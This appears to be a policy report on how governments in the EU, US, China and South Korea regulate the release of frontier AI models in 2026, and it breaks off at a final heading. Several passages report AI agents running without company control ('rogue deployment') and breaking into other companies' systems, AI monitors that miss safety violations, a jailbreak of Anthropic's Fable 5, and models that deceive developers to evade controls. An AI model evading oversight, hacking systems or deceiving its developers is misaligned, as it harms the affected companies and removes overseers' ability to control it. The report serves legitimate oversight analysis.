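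METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger of "rogue deployment" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which AI agents inside a company run without its permission or control. The trade outlet Forkast summarises the finding as internal agents having the means, motive and opportunity for it. Internal use of AI is also growing fast. Faisal reports that AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, and that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. De Zoete and Burnikell warned that such use could speed up AI development just as people become less able to monitor it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), by researchers in several countries including the United States and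 China, proposed minimum safeguards for AI-led research and development, including a requirement that developers disclose dangers to their home governments.

A model's abilities can also grow after release, even though its weights stay the same. For example, testers might clear a model in March because it loses track of a cyberattack after a few hours. If somebody then publishes a program in September that divides a long job among many copies of the model and keeps notes for them, the model could finish the attack, and the March result would be out of date. People may also discover abilities or faults that the model already had. AISI's incident with Mythos 5 came seven weeks after METR published its pre-deployment findings on the same model.

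Releasing a model's weights for download makes both problems worse, because nobody can recall or update the copies. An evaluator would therefore need to test the model without its safeguards and after extra training, and leave some margin for methods that do not yet exist.

### How far the remedies go

Four measures could supplement a single test before release. The table shows which of the gaps in timing each one closes.

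| Measure | Internal use before release | Abilities that grow after release | Weights that nobody can recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated testing | Only if it starts before staff use the model | Yes, for hosted models | No; it can only warn people |
| Continuous access for evaluators | Largely, if they can see internal use | Partly | Only until publication |
| Safety case | Only if due before internal use | Only if the developer keeps it up to date | Partly; it can require a margin for future methods |
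| Power to withdraw a model | Only if the law covers internal use | Yes, for hosted models | No |

Repeated testing is the simplest of these. A government could require a new test every few months, or whenever an important new tool appears, and the developer could tighten the safeguards in response. Testers would have more work over time, because they would have to retest old models as well as test new ones. Even if a model's weights had been published, hospitals or software companies could still learn from a later test what to defend against.

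Giving outside evaluators continuous access does the most to address the internal use of models. In September Amodei pledged to give them ongoing access like an employee's, comparing them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic gave METR such access in October (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). Working with METR had already exposed one problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during tests. The search missed an incident from January, which staff found only in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, but found no other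 case as severe.

Evaluators cannot read millions of transcripts themselves, so they too will probably have to rely on AI reviewers, which make mistakes. According to Faisal, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19 percent of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51 percent when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

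Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is no real check because it has too few staff and too many personal ties to the company, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its finding about the early warning threshold suggests that it will publish unwelcome conclusions despite these ties. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the ground that it could help rival developers. Outsiders, including regulators in other countries, therefore cannot check METR's published conclusion.

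The MP Liam Byrne raised these redactions with Burnham in Parliament on 30 November. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham had just proposed independent checks by experts "potentially embedded within the AI labs", but did not explain how a government would secure the evidence. A law could secure it by giving evaluators a right of access that the company cannot revoke, and by letting the regulator see information withheld from the public. Finding enough qualified evaluators would still be difficult.

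A safety case is useful mainly for deciding what to do before an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights. A regulator could ask the developer to explain why the model would remain acceptable if its safeguards were removed and better tools became available. If the developer has no convincing answer, it could offer hosted access instead.

The power to withdraw a model lets a government correct a mistake. The US export controls on Mythos and Fable in June 2026 had a similar effect. For hosted models, this power makes it less risky to allow a release on incomplete evidence, as long as somebody notices the danger in time. For models with downloadable weights, the government has to act before the weights are published.

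## What do existing laws require before release?

As of December 2026, frontier AI laws in the European Union and the United States require developers to assess their own models and disclose the results, but not to wait for an outside test or official approval before release. China does make companies wait, mainly so that officials can check the content a chatbot produces. The US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, since Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law.

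The last column of this table uses the first section's ladder of rules, which runs from publishing a safety framework (rung 1) to obtaining a licence (rung 5).

| Law | Due before release | Outside test or approval first? | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission, evaluation, risk reduction, security | No, but the voluntary Code of Practice usually requires an outside evaluator | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 (3 under the Code), with a power to block |
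| California SB 53 | Safety framework; risk report by the moment of release | No | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 2 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | No | Attorney General and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 2 |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | As in New York | No; the yearly audit is not tied to a release | Attorney General and the emergency management agency | As in New York | 2, and 3 for the audit |
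| China's Interim Measures | Security assessment and filing | Yes, in practice, for services open to the public | Cyberspace Administration | Set mostly by other laws; officials can suspend the service | Close to 5, mainly for content |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Risk assessment and risk management | No | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 2 |

### The European Union

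The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose models by how much computation was used to train them. Basic duties begin at 10^23 FLOP, according to CSIS, and the heaviest begin at 10^25, a tenth of California's threshold. The basic duties are mostly paperwork. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Models in the upper tier count as having "systemic risk". The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes this as a risk that is specific to highly capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can also move a model trained with less computation into the upper tier, so the developer of a dangerous model does not automatically avoid the heaviest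 duties by staying below the threshold.

A company's earliest duty is to notify the European Commission when it knows that it is building a model in the upper tier, as the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains. Four further duties have applied since August 2025. The company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses and documenting the results, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft and tampering.

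A company can do all of this itself, because the Act treats outside evaluation as optional. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which companies can voluntarily sign to help show compliance, is stricter. Signatories must use an outside evaluator unless the new model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they cannot find suitable experts. The second exception could apply often, because there are few qualified evaluators. The Code's safety chapter also commits signatories to send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, and to go ahead only if they themselves judge the remaining risk acceptable.

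Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it can choose another way to show this and has not promised to bring in an outside evaluator.

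For the first year the Commission could not penalise anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

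The EU can therefore block a release, and it is the only jurisdiction outside China where a law on general-purpose AI clearly grants that power over the most capable models. But it has no routine testing from which the AI Office could learn when to use the power. Officials may evaluate a model but are not required to do so before release. If an outside evaluator under the Code found on day 25 of a 30-day review that a model gave help towards a biological weapon, the evaluator could not stop the release. The Commission could, if it heard about the finding and acted within five days.

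So far the Commission has moved slowly. It says it prefers "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It already had a serious case to consider by then, because in July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. Soares reports complaints that Europe had responded with silence.

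In October the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which their agents had hacked other companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On 4 December Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that both companies were expected to face EU investigations over the summer's incidents. If those investigations had not yet begun in December, the October inquiries were probably informal.

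Staffing is part of the explanation. Soares counts 145 people at the AI Office, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. The two teams have 72 people between them, less than half the 160 that the think tank Pour Demain recommended for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, wants the office to focus on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems the only realistic course for now, because an office of this size could not test every new version of every model before release, even if the law required it to.

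The EU has also postponed AI rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. As Lawfare points out, the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, though it has caused confusion about the rules for those models.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws share a template that comes from California's SB 53. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Any developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a short transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, covering matters such as its intended uses, the languages it supports and how to contact the company. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include its risk summary and state how far outside evaluators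 were involved, though it does not have to involve any.

The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, requires the report "before, or concurrently with" the release. A developer can therefore comply by publishing the report at the same time as the model, before anyone outside the company has had a chance to read it. The public and the state can then use what they learn about the risks to decide what to defend against, but they learn it too late to influence the release.

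The strongest duty requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Its weakness is that a company has 30 days after making a material change to its framework to publish the new version and justify it. On the face of the text, a company could loosen a commitment, release a model the next day that the old version would not have allowed, and explain the change weeks later. Anyone who noticed could criticise the company, but the Attorney General would have difficulty showing a violation.

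After release, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law counts four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

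The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports, and only the Attorney General can sue. SB 53 gives neither of them the power to test a model or delay its release.

Its supporters would say this misses the point of the law, which is to generate evidence about the risks so that legislators can write better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma: making rules too early may entrench bad policy, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. The law has some prospect of producing that evidence, because the legislature found that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. Verification is much less developed. The report calls for California to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and make sure it receives enough information about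 serious incidents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses California's compute and revenue thresholds, and the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

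One clause in the New York law restricts deployment, but it is closer to business registration than to a safety licence. In the text printed by the New York State Senate (2026), no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about the model. The Act does not let officials refuse the statement because they consider a model dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

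New York gives its regulator more discretion than California does. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, will administer the Act. It can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, including having developers send it their frameworks. A future administration could use these powers to demand more information, but probably not to require approval before release, which the Act doesn't mention.

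Illinois has gone further on outside checks. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027 and to publish and follow a safety framework from January 2028. Yearly audits also start in 2028, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms that date for the law as enacted.

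The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the law, and the Act does not require it to test a model, so "safety audits of frontier models" overstates what these audits cover. With access to unredacted documents, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it departed from the rules and how well its internal controls work. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

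These are sensible protections against the evaluator shopping that Anthropic worries about, although the developer still picks its auditor. They do not make the audit a check on releases. A developer could pass with a dangerous model if its framework allowed the danger, and it could release several models between audits. CSIS describes the Illinois requirement as third-party evaluation, which is accurate in that the auditor evaluates the company's conduct, but readers could take it to mean that someone evaluates the model.

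New York may follow. In May 2026 the sponsor of the RAISE Act introduced a bill that would require a yearly outside report on whether each large developer had kept to its framework (New York State Senate, 2026). Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier with no financial tie to them. After that, they would have to choose one accredited by the state. The verifier would also check whether the company's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements about risk matched the findings, but it would have no authority over releases.

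All three states have prepared for a federal law. California and New York can let developers report incidents under a federal standard that is at least as strict as their own. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole Act, but only if that standard includes equivalent independent audits, so a law that required only disclosure would not qualify. Congress could still pre-empt all three states' laws.

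### China and South Korea

China has the most demanding procedure before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires the provider of any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators interpret this category broadly enough to include ordinary public chatbots. The provider submits the assessment results, and the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, examines the service before accepting the filing. In practice, the filing works much like a licence, because a public chatbot cannot properly launch until officials have accepted it.

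The assessment mainly concerns content. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, requires the provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider must also prepare at least 500 further questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The questions must cover risks including subversion of state power, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and violations of privacy.

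This is a real barrier before release, and it shows that a large country can run one without stopping its AI industry. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites assessments from mid-2026 that placed leading Chinese models about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. The barrier is much weaker evidence that a country could run a good test for catastrophic danger. Officials can check in a few seconds whether a chatbot refuses a political question, but experts may need weeks to test whether a model gives real help with a pathogen. A pass rate of 95 percent would also be far too low for a test of catastrophic danger, since one useful answer in 20 might be all that an attacker needed.

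The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover internal use or services sold only abroad. If a service from outside China breaks the rules, the regulator can have access to it blocked. Penalties come mostly from China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

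South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is closer to the American laws. Article 32 requires the company behind a very large AI system to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to report these steps to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is. The Act does not require outside testing, and companies can release a model without the ministry's approval.

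The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order can face a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), though the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone. The order and the publicity around it would matter far more than the fine to a company that spends billions on computing.

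Other governments have chosen not to use penalties. Prabhakar and colleagues describe Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 as relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and Britain as relying on existing regulators for each sector.

### Where the rules agree and differ

CSIS's comparison of nine frameworks, not all of which are laws, gives the fullest picture of what the European and American rules have in common. Six are state bills, including California's vetoed SB 1047 and two bills still before legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal from Anthropic. The comparison does not cover China or South Korea.

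The four measures common to all nine are a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk reduction. A company can adopt all four without giving outsiders access to its models. CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator" and doubts they would be enough. It cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism.

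The four differences CSIS found all concern scope. One is who must comply. California and New York regulate only developers, Illinois also sets rules for auditors, and SB 1047 would also have covered companies that rent out computing power.

The laws also differ in the size of the models they cover. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. From this list, CSIS concluded that California's law would cover only OpenAI and xAI, whereas the EU's upper tier would include all eighteen or so models. California's law probably covers more developers than that. Outsiders have to estimate training compute, so the list can miss models whose developers disclose little, and the state laws also count computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A threshold of 10^25 still covers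 more models than one of 10^26, and the difference affects smaller developers most.

The frameworks also differ over which risks a developer must consider. Every American bill covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most add loss of control over the model. The EU's Code adds risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A developer that sells a highly persuasive model in both the EU and the US has to assess for the Commission how the model affects elections, which the American laws mostly do not address.

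Finally, the laws differ in how much harm counts. New York and Illinois have adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets thresholds of more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers the death of even one person, as well as serious harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment. The American definition keeps attention on catastrophes, while the European one produces more reports, including some about accidents that have little to do with frontier capabilities, but can reveal a dangerous pattern before 50 people have been hurt.

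Deadlines for reporting incidents also vary. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. CSIS lists Illinois at 15 days, but the bill and the Illinois Senate Republicans' summary of the enacted law both give 72 hours. All three states require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code sets the deadline by the type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

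The laws differ more on outside audits than on any other measure that CSIS compared. Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws required these audits, but legislators removed the requirement as the bills advanced amid industry opposition. Illinois kept its requirement, and Michigan's pending bill includes one. Of the measures compared, outside audits are also the most likely to reveal a problem that a developer has missed or would prefer not to mention.

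### Two models from one company

The table lists the safety duties for each of two general-purpose models offered around the world by a hypothetical company that earns $2 billion a year. The company trained the smaller model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the larger with 10^27. The table shows the duties once the New York and Illinois laws are fully in force in 2028, assuming that no government changes its rules before then.

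| Place | Smaller model (5 × 10^25 FLOP) | Larger model (10^27 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notify the Commission; evaluate and attack-test; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model; complete the basic paperwork | The same |
| California | None | Follow a published framework; publish a risk report by the moment of release; report incidents within 15 days; send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
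| New York | None | As in California, with a disclosure statement and a 72-hour deadline for incidents |
| Illinois | None | As in New York, with a yearly independent audit |
| South Korea | None under Article 32 | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents and report to the ministry, if the model also meets the decree's other conditions |
| China | Security assessment and filing, if the service is open to the public | The same |

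The state laws do not cover the smaller model, even though the larger one makes their developer a "large frontier developer." The duties apply to frontier models, and a model counts as one only if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. California encourages companies to report incidents with other models but does not require it.

Further training could end that exemption. If the company uses another 6 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning to make the smaller model better at writing software, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, so the improved version is a frontier model and needs its own risk report. If the company used only 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would be 9 × 10^25 and the law would still not cover the model, however dangerous its new skills were. The AI Office, by contrast, can designate a model below its own threshold.

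The company's revenue affects its duties only in the American states. If revenue fell to $400 million, the company would still need a basic transparency report for the larger model and would still have to report incidents, but it would no longer need a safety framework, risk summaries or an audit. It would also no longer face the main fines, which all three states impose only on large developers. Its duties in Europe would stay the same, though the maximum fine would fall with turnover until it reached €15 million.

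With $2 billion in annual revenue, the company could be fined at most $60 million, or 3 percent, by the Commission. A first violation in any of the three states would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.05 percent of annual revenue. A company that broke several rules could face several fines, but delaying an important release by even a week might cost it more. The state laws therefore probably work mainly through publicity and the risk that a false statement comes to light in a later lawsuit.

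Now suppose an agent running on the larger model breaks into another company's servers and causes $40 million in damage without hurting anyone. California, New York and Illinois would probably not require a report. Because nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, the incident would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the EU's Code, a signatory would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission might then be able to act against the developer, depending on how the lawyers' dispute over the Act's reach is resolved.

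## What happened when the United States held back AI models in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, the US government in practice decided when Anthropic and OpenAI could offer their newest models to the public, although no law required either company to ask permission. The government's only legally binding step was an export control directive that took two Anthropic models off the market for 19 days. Its other steps were requests and voluntary arrangements.

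| Date in 2026 | Event | Could the company lawfully have refused? |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic offers Mythos only to a chosen group of users | The choice was Anthropic's own |
| 5 May | More leading developers agree to let CAISI test models before release | Yes |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access | Yes |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No |
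| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request | Yes |
| 1 July | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return | – |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 | – |
| 3 August | The White House announces that its testing framework is final but does not publish it | Yes, if the framework follows the order |
| 25 September | News outlets report a request to keep new models from British testers until US agencies have seen them | Yes |
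| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the administration has dropped that request | – |

### From Mythos to an executive order

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April alarmed officials because a model that finds thousands of software flaws could help attack government networks. White House National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The technology industry and other parts of the White House objected.

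Voluntary testing expanded instead. Anthropic and OpenAI had let CAISI test their models before release since 2024, and on 5 May other leading developers agreed to do the same. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, wanted testing to stay voluntary. It endorsed a suggestion by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies share any model with materially new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before release. This would need no new law.

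President Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, objecting to "certain aspects" of the text. The postponement reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft included a request for 90 days' access to new models, which the final version cut to 30 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

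Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It puts the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, in charge of using classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early.

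The order is narrower than most of the laws and proposals described so far. Models qualify based only on their hacking ability, so a model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also doesn't mention CAISI, the agency with the most experience testing these models, although it gives a consulting role to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

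The 30-day period ends when the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* pointed out. Many news reports wrongly described it as a review before public release. A developer that handed over a model to the government on 1 September could give it to partners on 1 October, but the order sets no date for releasing it to anyone else. If the developer and the government agreed, the model might never reach the public.

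Clause 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". CSIS called the order timid. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) was more favourable, arguing that the clause ruled out an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI, but that the same section began to build the government test a mandatory system would need to show when a model has become dangerous.

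### How export controls removed a model from everyone

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive.

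CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* noted that the directive did not order a general shutdown. The shutdown happened because Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreigners from Americans. US law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even on American soil, so blocking internet addresses abroad would not have been enough. An AI company may know a customer's email address and payment card, but rarely their citizenship. If 200 staff at an Ohio hospital shared one account and one of them was Canadian, the company would have had to identify that person or cut off the hospital. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed to check users' nationality.

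The directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government knew a complete withdrawal was the only way to comply, and wanted that outcome. Whatever the government intended, a power over foreigners had the effect of a domestic recall, which Congress had never authorised for AI models.

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, and Transformer reported that the tip had apparently come from Amazon. According to Anthropic, the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

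An unnamed official gave Axios a different explanation, which Transformer quotes. The official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government's national security systems were better protected, perhaps within a few weeks. The difference matters because Anthropic could have fixed a jailbreak itself, but not weak government networks. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that customers got the models back on 1 July, which fits the official's timetable.

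The government needed export controls because the executive order gave it no power to stop a release. Just Security argued that the administration could lawfully create a licensing system only by relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by getting a new one from Congress. The courts would quickly block a licensing system that had no plausible basis in statute.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, called the June directive a "stark contradiction" of clause 3(c). Politically it was, but the clause limits only what that section of the order authorises, not the government's other powers. Another provision states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A developer could challenge an export control directive on other grounds, but it could not win just by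 showing that officials had broken the order's promise.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that officials had asked it to start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the partners as vetted by the government. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, after a delay of 12 days.

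No known law barred OpenAI from launching the model to everyone on 26 June. The Center for American Progress argues that the directive against Anthropic two weeks earlier served as an implicit threat, and the timing makes this plausible. OpenAI also had other reasons to cooperate. It has a contract to provide AI on the Defense Department's classified systems, and it had itself just proposed compulsory government testing.

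*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats the episode as evidence that the government had not singled out Anthropic and that an industry-wide policy was emerging. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 18 July the administration was also dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

The executive order had given officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official said on 3 August that it was final. The White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would begin using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was meant to test models' hacking capabilities, according to *US finalises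 voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open-weight models. It quoted Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because it depends on developers' cooperation. That is a fair point about foreign companies, but the gap could also cover an American company that published a model's weights, which is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

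By early September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the framework after requesting documents about it under the Freedom of Information Act, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government then released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed very little. The White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents, despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

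Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass them, and a list of hacking tasks might help attackers. But these concerns would not justify hiding which models the framework covers, how long a review can last or how a company can contest the result. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) was among the early criticisms of the secrecy, and in mid-October Conner still listed the framework's coverage as an open question.

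### Effects abroad

The June directive cut off Americans and every user outside the United States. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described it as a direct expression of the control the US can exert over any AI company, and as a sign that decisions about access were moving out of open politics and into national security. A later section covers what this means for countries that depend on American models.

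Britain was affected in a second way in September. Its AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, alongside the US government and private testers. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story it ran on 25 September, reported that the White House had asked the two companies to hold new models back from the institute because it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before they were shared with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies."

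The security argument has some force. If a new model can find flaws in American networks, every additional organisation with access is another place where someone could steal or misuse it. But unless the companies delayed their launches, the request would have left Britain's experts less time to find faults that American testers had missed. If a company gave the US government 30 days and still launched after 35, AISI would have had only five days, less than the week or two that its automated checks alone take.

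On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later, Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments among the matters that the unpublished framework left unclear, so no public rule protects Britain's renewed access.

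### Was it licensing?

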